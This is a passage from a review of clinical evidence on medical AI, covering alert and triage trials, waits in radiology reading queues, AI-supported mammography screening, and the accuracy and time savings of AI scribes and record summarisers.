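A trial can make safety one of its main outcomes. *Procalcitonin testing combined with NEWS2 evaluation compared with usual care* reports a trial in England and Wales of a blood test, not an AI tool, to guide antibiotic treatment for suspected sepsis. The trial's two main outcomes covered effectiveness and safety, including deaths. About a fifth of the 7,667 participants did not consent to stay in the trial after randomisation, but the researchers had ethical approval to count deaths among them. Trials of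 sepsis alerts could do the same, with antibiotic use and deaths as the two main outcomes.

### Reviews of randomised AI trials

The same gaps appear in trials of other kinds of medical AI. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials published up to November 2023. Of these, 70 (81%) had a favourable main result, but 54 (63%) took place at a single centre, and 46 (54%) used a main outcome such as the number of growths detected during a colonoscopy. Han and colleagues suspect publication bias, since researchers may be less likely to publish a disappointing trial.

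The median trial had 359 patients. Researchers would need nearly 11,000 patients in each group, before allowing for clustering, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 2% to 1.5%. Most AI trials were therefore too small to detect a realistic effect on survival, whether benefit or harm.

AI didn't reliably save time. Of the 52 trials that measured how long the work took, 18 found a significant reduction, 13 a significant increase and 21 no clear change. Twelve of the 13 increases were in gastroenterology trials, perhaps partly because doctors who find more growths have more to remove.

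Taj and colleagues' newer, narrower review covers AI decision support in general adult medicine. Process measures such as time to antibiotics improved consistently. Only one of the review's six randomised trials had death as the main outcome, and in that trial the effect was concentrated in patients the algorithm had rated as high risk.

Studies of clinical AI report harms poorly. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care* found that only 2 of 11 studies had planned to monitor adverse events, mostly by asking patients about side effects. None reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it. The problem extends beyond AI. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 133 trial reports in leading medical journals, of which 27% gave no information on severe adverse events.

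### VITAL-MD, a current design

VITAL-MD is a stepped-wedge trial in four South Korean hospitals, and Kim and colleagues published its protocol in October 2026. It tests DeepCARS, software from VUNO that uses four vital signs to predict cardiac arrest within 24 hours. The trial year had five periods of 2.4 months, with a week's gap after each switch to limit overlap between old and new care. Before a hospital switched to the new care, the software still calculated scores but hid them from ward staff, so the researchers can identify high-risk patients in the same way throughout.

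The design avoids a problem with the Kaiser, Stanford and New Jersey studies, which couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the people who responded to it. All four Korean hospitals already had a rapid response team, which kept its usual procedures. Each hospital also chose an alert threshold that would produce about as many alerts as its existing system. If patients do better, a new team or more alerts is unlikely to be the reason.

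The main outcome is cardiac arrest on a general ward among patients whose score passes the threshold. Kim and colleagues calculated that they needed 7,002 of these patients, out of about 72,700 admissions, to detect a 40% reduction, from 6.7% to 4.0%. Detecting a reduction half as large would take roughly four times as many patients, so a result with no significant difference might not rule out a worthwhile benefit.

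The number of ward cardiac arrests can also fall without more patients surviving. The trial counts an arrest only if it requires resuscitation, and the protocol lists recommending a do-not-resuscitate order as a possible response to an alert. It also lists recommending transfer to intensive care, where an arrest would no longer count as a ward arrest. In-hospital deaths from any cause, a secondary outcome, will therefore be at least as informative as the main outcome.

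Kim and colleagues describe the risk to patients as minimal because the software adds a safety measure to usual care. But under the protocol, the software also replaces the conventional warning score in the patient's record. A patient could be worse off if the old score would have flagged them and the new one does not. The main analysis leaves out patients who never pass the new threshold, though the researchers plan secondary analyses of those patients and of all admissions.

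An independent safety board reviewed the cardiac arrest rate at three points during the trial. The protocol required a closer investigation only if the rate rose by more than 50% compared with the same season in earlier years. Staff at each hospital's regular meetings on deaths and cardiac arrests could also report a suspected harm directly to the board.

VUNO employs some of the researchers and hosts the trial database, but its staff can't see patients' outcomes until the data are final, and an outside statistician will do the analysis. Recruitment ended in March 2026, and Kim and colleagues expect to submit the first results for publication in 2027.

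## Faster reading of scans in triage and screening

Triage software for scans only changes the order in which radiologists read them, whereas ward warning systems are meant to make staff do something extra for a patient. The software checks each new scan for one urgent condition, such as a brain bleed. If it finds signs of the condition, it moves the scan up the reading list or sends an alert to a doctor's phone. Radiologists still read every scan, and no faster than before, so reading one patient's scan sooner makes other patients wait longer for theirs.

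Suppose 20 head scans are waiting for one radiologist, who takes 6 minutes to read each. Two of the scans, the tenth and twelfth in the queue, show a bleed. The software flags the tenth, misses the twelfth, and raises false alarms on three scans further down the queue.

| Scan | Original place | Original wait, in minutes | New place | New wait, in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed, flagged | 10 | 54 | 1 | 0 |
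| Bleed, missed | 12 | 66 | 15 | 84 |
| False alarm | 14 | 78 | 2 | 6 |
| False alarm | 17 | 96 | 3 | 12 |
| False alarm | 20 | 114 | 4 | 18 |

The radiologist reads the flagged bleed immediately. The patient with the missed bleed waits 18 minutes longer, because three healthy people have moved ahead.

The average wait for flagged scans falls from 85.5 minutes to 9. A hospital that published only this figure would be reporting mostly on people with nothing wrong, and would leave out the missed bleed. The average for the two patients with bleeds, which falls from 60 minutes to 42, is a fairer measure, but it doesn't show that one of them waits longer. Across all 20 scans, the average wait is 57 minutes with or without the software.

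Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, argue for counting every patient who has the disease. They work at the FDA, and their measure is:

average wait with disease = sensitivity × wait if flagged + (1 − sensitivity) × wait if not flagged

One of their examples has a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 89%, disease in 10% of patients, and one radiologist who takes 10 minutes per scan and is busy 80% of the time. Standard queueing formulas give an average wait of 40 minutes without the software. With it, flagged scans wait 1.8 minutes and the rest wait 49.2, if the radiologist interrupts routine scans to read flagged ones:

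(0.95 × 1.8) + (0.05 × 49.2) = 4.2 minutes

The average patient with the disease therefore waits about 36 minutes less, while the 5% whom the software misses wait about 9 minutes longer. Thompson and colleagues put the average reduction at about an hour, which looks too high because it is longer than the original wait. They estimate a reduction of only about 2 minutes when the radiologist is busy 30% of the time, because there is hardly any queue.

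Patients whose emergency the software doesn't look for can also lose time. Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, simulated a reading list of brain scans with software that flagged blocked arteries and subdural bleeds but not subarachnoid bleeds, which are also urgent. In the simulation, patients with subarachnoid bleeds waited significantly longer than they would have without software.

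The alert threshold affects these delays too. In a simpler simulation with only the blocked-artery software, the threshold that saved the most time for patients with blocked arteries delayed patients with subdural bleeds by just under 15 minutes. Lowering it further caused more false alarms and increased that delay to about 50 minutes. Nobody has yet checked the simulations that cover several conditions against a real hospital's reading list.

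### What US clearance requires

The FDA created a category for triage software in February 2018, when it authorised a stroke product from Viz.ai. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) wrote the category into federal regulations, and later products can enter it through the 510(k) route. The software may notify clinicians about a scan, but it may not mark the location of a finding or remove any scan from the reading queue.

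The rule requires manufacturers to show that their product provides "effective triage", for example by getting prioritised images reviewed sooner. They must report that result and the software's diagnostic accuracy in the labelling, so a product can't get clearance on speed alone.

Submissions mainly test the software by itself, according to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*. The usual measures are sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and time to notification, which is how long the software takes to send its alert. If an alert arrives after 3 minutes and the doctor opens the scan 40 minutes later, the time to notification is still 3 minutes.

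The FDA's order lists both harms in the queue example, a missed case and the delay to other patients' scans. The FDA relies on testing and labelling to control them. But the rule does not specifically require a manufacturer to measure how long missed patients wait, or whether patients recover better.

Triage software still needs FDA clearance. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the software company Harrison.ai to exempt triage software and several other kinds of radiology AI from 510(k) review under certain conditions. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that Harrison.ai argued in the petition that radiologists readily detect changes in a product's safety. The FDA disagreed because the true diagnosis may not be known until after the software has misled someone. It also said that over several years it had put on hold every submission it eventually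 cleared under one product code, each time partly because of problems with performance testing or results.

### Stroke alerts in Houston

Stroke is a good test of triage because delay directly harms patients. When a clot blocks one of the brain's large arteries, more brain tissue dies the longer the artery stays blocked. Doctors can often remove the clot with a thrombectomy, passing a device up through a blood vessel, usually from the groin.

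*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a stepped-wedge trial of Viz.ai's software at four stroke centres in the Houston area. The centres started using the software in random order, except that the academic hospital went last because it needed more time to prepare. The trial included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy.

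The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 100 minutes before the alerts were introduced and 88 minutes after. The adjusted reduction was 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2), nearly all of it between the scan and the procedure. Patients were therefore treated sooner, whereas most studies of triage software measure only earlier steps between faster output and better outcomes.

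It is unclear whether patients recovered better. Ninety days later, 42% of patients treated with the alerts were functionally independent, compared with 32% without them. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0, so the alerts could have helped a lot or done harm. That interval is much wider than it should be for 243 patients, which suggests that the researchers had 90-day results for only a minority of them.

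Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, a difference too large for 11 minutes to explain easily. The researchers did not adjust this comparison for hospital or for changes over time. Fewer of the later patients (13%, compared with 21%) had a blocked internal carotid artery, which makes death more likely. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues say the explanation is not immediately clear.

The trial did not measure how often the software was wrong or delays to other patients' scans. It included only patients who had a thrombectomy, so anyone whose clot was missed by both the software and the doctors would not appear in it. A companion analysis, *Effect Of Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection On Endovascular Therapy Treatment Rate* (Sheth, 2023), found that the software did not significantly change the share of patients with a blocked artery who had a thrombectomy. The software seems to have sped up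 treatment for patients whom doctors would have treated anyway.

Much of the 11 minutes saved may have come from the phone app that delivered the alerts, rather than from the image analysis. The app also let the whole team view the scan and message each other. Ebirim, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Workflow improvements from automated large vessel occlusion detection algorithms*, analysed 101 of the trial's patients and found that treatment times were 2.6 minutes shorter for each additional message per patient. The number of people using the app made no clear difference. Keen teams may both send more messages and work faster, so this doesn't prove that the messages saved the time. A trial that gave every hospital the app but only some of them the automatic detection would separate the two effects.

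### Brain bleeds and lung clots

Studies of brain-bleed triage have produced conflicting results on speed. For *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Savage, Tanwar and colleagues tested a product from Aidoc at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. The study covered nearly 10,000 head scans from 2021, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*.

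In *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?*, Enesco found that reports on scans showing a bleed took an average of 149.9 minutes with the software and 147.1 without it, so on average the software saved no time that could have helped patients recover. The radiologists' specificity fell slightly, from 99.8% without the software to 99.3% with it. That means about seven false diagnoses per 1,000 scans without a bleed instead of two.

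*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* reports a more favourable result for Aidoc's software at an academic medical centre. The researchers measured how long each scan waited before a radiologist opened it:

| Patients | Average wait in minutes, not flagged | Average wait in minutes, flagged | Median wait in minutes, not flagged | Median wait in minutes, flagged |
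|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 85 | 72 | 16 | 14 |
| Inpatients | 390 | 352 | 298 | 298 |
| Outpatients | 674 | 70 | 326 | 35 |

The time saved was greatest for outpatients, although the software flagged only 39 of their scans. For emergency patients, the difference could easily be due to chance. Radiologists were already opening half of the emergency scans within about 15 minutes, which left little time to save.

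These figures compare flagged scans with unflagged ones, so some of the gap may come from unflagged scans waiting longer than they used to. The software's measured sensitivity was 88.4%, so about one bleed in nine was among the unflagged scans, where the average outpatient waited more than 11 hours.

A second study avoided one source of bias by not telling radiologists that the software had reordered their list. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* reports that the median time to a report on flagged routine scans fell from 512 minutes to 19. That is a large gain for the flagged patients, but the figure, like the average in the queue example, leaves out missed bleeds.

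Some speed claims aren't based on how long patients waited. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* gives an average interpretation time of 11.9 minutes for the software and 70.9 minutes for radiologists, on scans from 375 emergency patients. The fastest radiologist time was 28 minutes, so the radiologists' times presumably include waiting as well as reading. Patients would benefit from the 59-minute difference only if doctors acted on the software's result before a radiologist had read the scan. Nearly 63% of the patients had a bleed, so the sample was also very different from an ordinary emergency list.

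#### Shorter hospital stays

Petry and colleagues compared how long patients stayed in hospital before and after one centre adopted Aidoc's triage. According to *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, the average stay for patients with a brain bleed fell from 10.92 days to 9.62. The title of their paper also reports shorter stays for patients with pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs.

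A saving of 1.3 days is far longer than any wait for a report, so faster reading could explain it only by preventing complications. As in other before-and-after studies, something else may have changed at the hospital, or the software may have added milder cases to the count. Length of stay is also a weak outcome measure, because a patient who dies early has a short stay. This comparison of hospital stays is the only evidence here for the speed claim about lung clots, and it includes no accuracy figures.

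### Chest X-rays and the wait for a lung cancer diagnosis

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of LungIMPACT, the largest trial of scan triage, which followed patients through to treatment. Its analysis covered 93,326 chest X-rays that GPs and other primary care staff had requested at five NHS trusts in England. Software from Qure.ai analysed every X-ray and, on randomly chosen days, sent suspicious ones for immediate reporting.

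| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| CT scan, all patients who had one | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the time to a report got significantly shorter. The next step was not significantly faster, and the stage of cancer at diagnosis didn't change significantly, so there is no sign that doctors caught the disease earlier.

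The 13 hours saved are about 1% of the 46 days that patients waited for a diagnosis. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-day improvement, so it could not have detected a gain of half a day. Such a small gain would hardly matter to patients who then waited weeks for a scan. Only 172 of the 13,347 CT scans took place on the same day as the X-ray, the timing that national guidance recommends.

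The saving may be smaller than 13 hours. Reports took a day or two, so X-rays from different days were probably waiting in the same list. Flagged X-rays from days with prioritisation could then have been read ahead of X-rays from days without it, delaying reports in the comparison group. A hospital that used prioritisation every day would not gain that part of the 13 hours.

In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days, compared with 63 days under routine reporting. The study included only 49 cancers, but the difference suggests that hospitals need free CT appointments more than a reordered reading list. Woznitza and colleagues advise the NHS not to include prioritisation when it installs chest X-ray software for this purpose.

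#### Disagreements between the software and the report

Readers in both groups could see the software's marks on every X-ray, so LungIMPACT tested prioritisation and can't show whether having the software is better than not having it. The researchers did check the software's accuracy by asking experts to review X-rays on which it and the written report disagreed. The two disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, 30% of the total.

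The published abstract states that experts identified actionable findings in 6,750 of the X-rays (23.9%). This appears to be a mistake. The experts reviewed only 26,505 X-rays, and their recommendations for further action add up to 4,994, or 18.8% of those reviewed. The remaining 1,756 of the 6,750 are X-rays that nobody reviewed, because the researchers had capped the number of reviews for less serious findings.

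Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients. The software had rated 55 of their X-rays as normal, so prioritisation could not have helped those patients. In another 53 cases, the software had flagged the X-ray but the reader had reported it as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when the software and the reader had both found an abnormality. In some of the 53 cases, the reader may have wrongly dismissed a correct flag, which faster reading would not prevent. Woznitza and colleagues know of only a few definite errors, however.

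### Fewer readings in Swedish breast screening

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. To save time, the MASAI trial used software called Transpara to decide which mammograms needed both. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

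The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the reading workload fell by 44% and that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Sánchez summarises an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

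Finding more cancers doesn't show that the programme missed fewer. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms, and software that found many of these would raise the detection rate without helping anyone. Without a second reader, the programme could also miss a few fast-growing cancers, which would look the same as healthy results at the time of screening.

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled round. Some weren't yet visible at screening, but readers missed others. If the time saved on reading had led to more missed cancers, the number of interval cancers should have risen. This count includes any cancers that radiologists missed because the software hadn't marked them, as happened with mammogram readers in the Nottingham experiment.

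Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that interval, an 18% increase, is just below the 20% limit the researchers set before the analysis, and would mean about three extra interval cancers per 10,000 women. In a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the researchers acknowledge that the trial lacked the statistical power to show a reduction. The trial is good evidence that the shorter reading time did not cause a large increase in missed cancers, but weaker evidence that the software prevented any.

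Sensitivity was significantly higher with the software, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity in a screening trial needs some care:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

With the software, sensitivity is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If the software had found the same extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have been 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%. Most of the improvement could therefore come from finding cancers that would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Many of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding such cancers early may well save lives, but showing whether fewer women die will take much longer follow-up.

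Of these studies, MASAI provides the strongest support for a time saving. It measured accuracy and an outcome that could have revealed harm from the reduced workload, and neither was worse. The time saved was radiologists' time, so the trial did not test whether women got their results or treatment sooner.

The result also depends on how the programme used the software. A clinic where only one radiologist reads each mammogram has no second reading to save. A programme that replaced that remaining reader with software would take a risk that MASAI did not test. New versions of the software can also change how many cancers get a second reading. In Norwegian screening data, Transpara 1.7, the version used in the trial, gave the top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rules, the newer version would send about half as many of those cancers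 to a single reader. The share of interval cancers with the top score hardly changed, from 45.0% with version 1.7 to 44.5% with version 2.1.

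## Faster notes, record summaries and patient messages

The MASAI researchers could count the cancers that a shorter reading process might have missed, but errors in written text are harder to count. A visit note contains dozens of statements, any of which may be wrong, and the most dangerous error may be an omission. Most trials of note-writing tools have focused on minutes saved and how clinicians feel.

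### What each tool does and what the clinician checks

An ambient scribe records a visit, often on the clinician's phone, and turns the speech into text. A language model then drafts a note, which the clinician edits and signs. She has to check, often from memory, that the draft matches her own findings and decisions and what the patient said.

*Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe's errors at a Dutch-language clinic. The scribe turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care, and nebivolol, a heart drug, into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". It also drafted advice to continue chemotherapy after a patient described a history of cancer. Most doctors would notice plant care in a list of drugs, but a real drug with the wrong dose would be much easier to miss.

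A summarising tool selects notes from the record, and a language model condenses them. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* describes an early version at UC San Diego that drew on discharge summaries, emergency notes and outpatient notes. The notes and the summary together could not exceed 8,192 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 6,000 words. The clinician should check the summary against the original notes for errors and important omissions.

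Reply-drafting tools write an answer to a patient's message for a doctor or nurse to edit and send. The first hospitals began using Epic's version in April 2023, according to Epic (2025). Staff have to check the advice and whether the patient needs an urgent phone call instead of a written reply.

Hospitals may not have chosen these tools individually. Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), which argues for outside evaluation, estimates that 70% to 80% of AI deployments arrive switched on by default with the record software. It puts Epic's summariser at more than 16 million uses a month.

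### Minutes saved on visit notes

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial at UCLA, led by Paul Lukac, that randomised 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, the rival scribe Nabla, or their usual methods. The trial ran for two months and used the record system's logs to measure how long physicians spent writing each note.

With Nabla, average documentation time fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. It also fell by 18 seconds in the control group, so Nabla accounted for about 23 of the 41 seconds saved. Without a control group, Nabla's effect would have appeared to be the full 41 seconds. The adjusted reduction was 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). DAX made no significant difference.

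Physicians used Nabla in 29.5% of visits. If all the time saved came from those visits, physicians saved about 78 seconds on each note that Nabla drafted.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) found a larger saving in Wisconsin with a scribe made by Abridge. The trial's 66 clinicians started using it in three randomly assigned waves and used it for a median of 71% of notes. After the researchers removed extreme values, clinicians spent about 20 minutes less on notes per eight-hour day. Work outside normal hours also appeared to fall, but the change was no longer significant after a similar correction.

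A larger, non-randomised study covered five US academic centres. Clinicians with AI scribes spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*. They also completed about one extra visit every two weeks. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports the added revenue as $167 per clinician per month.

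Shroff (2026), in *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes reduce clinician documentation time by 16 minutes*, reported the same study's savings as 16 minutes per visit. That would be more than five hours over 20 visits, but UCLA's physicians spent less than five minutes on a note to begin with.

#### Savings that clinicians report

Survey results are more favourable than log data. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (2025) surveyed clinicians before they got a scribe and 30 days afterwards. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, and clinicians reported 0.90 hours less after-hours documentation, according to HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout*. In the five-centre study, which used a comparison group, time in the record outside working hours did not change significantly.

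Some documentation may also move to after the shift. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, doctors spent 72.6 seconds less per patient on documentation during the shift but 9.1 seconds more after it.

The evidence that scribes reduce burnout is better than the evidence that they reduce evening work. In Wisconsin, the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, although Consultant360 reports that professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. At UCLA, burnout scores improved by about 7% with both scribes, even though DAX saved no measurable time. Doctors may find it less tiring to talk to a patient without typing. But they knew whether they had a scribe, and people who want to keep a new tool may rate their work more favourably.

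### How the trials measured note errors

The UCLA researchers asked physicians how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies. The average answer was "occasionally", and the most common errors were omissions and wrong pronouns. One patient had a mild adverse event. Physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so the survey could not measure how many they missed in the notes they signed.

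The Wisconsin team used a language model to grade 7,966 of the notes. The average accuracy score was 4.44 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.93. Both figures would be about the same if a quarter of the notes scored 3 and the rest scored 5, so many notes could be flawed despite the good average.

Afshar and Baumann also found that the diagnoses in AI-drafted notes matched the final bill better than those in notes written by people (6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94). This is useful to a billing department, but the note and the bill could both list the same wrong diagnosis.

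The vendor could change its software without telling the hospital, so the team checked documentation and usage measures for shifts every two weeks and found none. Such measures would show that doctors had stopped using the scribe, but probably not that the scribe had started adding made-up symptoms to notes.

Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) randomised 160 clinicians to try two AI scribes in turn. The trial was designed to compare burnout, satisfaction and efficiency, so it gives hospitals little evidence about errors. MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026) reports a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which people wrote better notes than the scribes did.

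### Longer replies and unsafe drafts

AI-drafted replies to patients have not clearly saved time. At UC San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues found in 2024 that doctors with access to drafts spent about 22% more time reading messages and sent replies that were about 18% longer, while their reply time did not change significantly. In a Stanford study the same year, Garcia and colleagues also found no time saving, though clinicians reported less burnout. Those clinicians used the drafts for only about a fifth of replies.

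Chen and colleagues had cancer specialists assess GPT-4's answers to simulated questions from patients. In about 7% of assessments, the specialists judged that sending the draft unedited could cause severe harm. Whether such a draft reaches a patient depends on the person checking it. Biro and colleagues planted errors in some of the drafts in a simulated inbox used by 20 primary care doctors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unedited. As in most automation-bias experiments, no real patients were involved.

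### Invented details at Mount Sinai

Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, who evaluated Epic's IP Insights summariser across Mount Sinai's seven hospitals. Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found it easy to use. Only 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little checking.

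The researchers built an automated detector that split each summary into single statements and flagged those it classified as invented. In 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements, or about seven of the 60 statements in an average summary.

Yesil Science describes these statements as fabricated, but the detector can be wrong. The researchers compared it with physicians' judgements on 295 statements, and the two agreed on 96.95%. Assuming the detector was equally accurate on the other summaries, the true rate of fabrication would be about 9% if all the disagreements were false alarms, and about 15% if they were all missed fabrications. That range is uncertain because the 295 statements came from only five summaries.

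The 11.79% figure also gives every statement equal weight, whether it concerns an allergy or the date of a routine test. An older study, *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), gives some indication of how serious errors are. Reviewers found invented information in 42% of 100 GPT-4 summaries and omissions in 47%. The average harm score for an error was 0.57 out of 7, and only three errors could have caused permanent harm or worse, but inaccuracies and inventions were most common in the plan for the patient's care, where they could do the most harm.

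Omissions from the Mount Sinai summaries are harder to judge. The summariser used an average of 5.8% of the available notes, but hospital notes often repeat each other, so it may have lost less than 94% of the information. A detector that checks the statements in a summary can't find facts that were left out. To count omissions, physicians would have to read the full record, list the facts a colleague needs, and check which ones are missing from the summary.

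When the tool summarized the same patient twice, the two summaries had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Some differences may be harmless, such as which minor details each summary included, but two doctors could start from different accounts of the same patient.

### Seven answers to the same question

A tool can give consistent answers that are wrong. The University of California San Diego's hospitals use a language model, Llama 3.1, to help report how well they treat sepsis. The model answers each question about a patient's notes seven times, and the system takes the majority answer.

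Noori and colleagues analysed 3,766 MedLog records for 48 of these patients. They measured agreement as the share of answer pairs that matched. Seven answers make 21 pairs, so if six answers are "yes" and one is "no", 15 pairs match and agreement is 71%.

Agreement averaged 95.4% across all questions but 88.4% on whether the patient had severe sepsis. The model was more consistent when copying a recorded fact than when interpreting a doctor's notes. Its answers agreed with each other 98.9% of the time on where a patient went after discharge, but only 90.0% on whether a note showed that the patient had already left.

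Suppose the model says "yes" 94% of the time when asked repeatedly about one patient. The expected agreement is:

0.94² + 0.06² = 0.89

This is close to the figure for severe sepsis, and it is the same whether "yes" is right or wrong. If a doctor writes that sepsis needs to be ruled out and the model treats this as a diagnosis, it may make the same mistake all seven times, producing 100% agreement and a wrong majority vote.

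Disagreement does reveal some mistakes, because two different answers to a yes-or-no question can't both be right. At 88.4% agreement, at least about 6% of the individual answers about severe sepsis must have been wrong, though the vote may have corrected many of them. Measuring the accuracy of the final answers would require trained reviewers to answer the same questions from the notes without seeing the model's output.

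### Errors in notes written without AI

The fair comparison for an AI draft is the note a busy doctor would have written. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior physicians judged summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or an AI had written them. They rated the two kinds about equal in overall quality and preferred neither. Healthcare Innovation reports that the AI summaries contained more omissions and inaccuracies, but that the physicians' summaries were just as likely to contain apparently invented details. Some of the physicians' details may have been true, since a physician can know things that aren't yet in the notes.

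*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found that the two kinds of summary had similar overall scores across 292 pairs at a Dutch hospital. But 95.5% of the physicians' summaries were trusted by both reviewers, compared with 85.3% of the AI's.

AI drafts can have other advantages. In *Study*, Spangler (2026) reports Stony Brook University researchers' finding that AI wrote simpler and more concise care plans for patients leaving hospital than doctors did. In Wisconsin, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. Patients there described clinicians as more attentive, though only 20 were interviewed. *Beyond Time Saved* also notes that doctors with burnout report more medical errors, so less exhausted doctors might make fewer, but the trials have not tested this.

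### The cost of checking

A draft saves the most time when the doctor hardly checks it. Suppose she takes 5 minutes to write a note, and 3 in 100 of her notes contain a serious error. An AI scribe makes a serious error in 10 of every 100 drafts. She can skim each draft in 1.5 minutes and catch 30% of the errors, or check it thoroughly in 4 minutes and catch 90%.

| For 100 notes | Written by the doctor | AI draft, skimmed | AI draft, checked thoroughly |
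|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's time, in minutes | 500 | 150 | 400 |
| Time saved, in minutes | – | 350 | 100 |
| Serious errors in the signed notes | 3 | 7 | 1 |

If a study measured only time, skimming the scribe's notes would look best, even though it more than doubles the number of serious errors. When the doctor checks the notes thoroughly, they are safer than the ones she writes herself, and she still saves an hour and 40 minutes. She has to catch at least 70% of the scribe's errors for the notes to be as safe as her own.

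Doctors are strongly tempted to skim, because thorough checking takes an extra 250 minutes to catch six more errors, or about 42 minutes per error. If a better scribe made only one serious error in 100 notes, each extra error caught would take about seven hours. Skimming would then be reasonable, since the signed notes would still contain fewer errors than the doctor's own. But if an update raised the error rate back to 10 in 100, doctors in the habit of skimming would miss seven of those errors.

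Doctors at NYU Langone seem to have checked AI drafts too lightly. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025), residents had limited time to edit summaries written by AI or by physicians. They changed a smaller share of the AI text, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. A hospital that judged quality by the amount of editing would have rated the AI summaries higher.

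Software can make drafts easier to check. Stanford University (2026) describes a ten-week pilot on a 24-bed Stanford unit in which 11 physicians received drafted discharge summaries by email each morning. The system searched its own drafts for invented details and linked every statement to its source note, according to epocrates. About two-thirds of the physicians felt it saved them time, but the measured saving was at most 2.9 minutes and not statistically significant. Hughes quotes the researchers' view that hospitals urgently need to establish safety "before demonstrating efficacy at scale".

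Links don't help a doctor find omissions, because a missing statement has no link. To find one, she would have to read the rest of the record, which the summary was supposed to spare her. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, physicians with summaries of heart-failure patients' records did not answer questions about those patients significantly faster overall.

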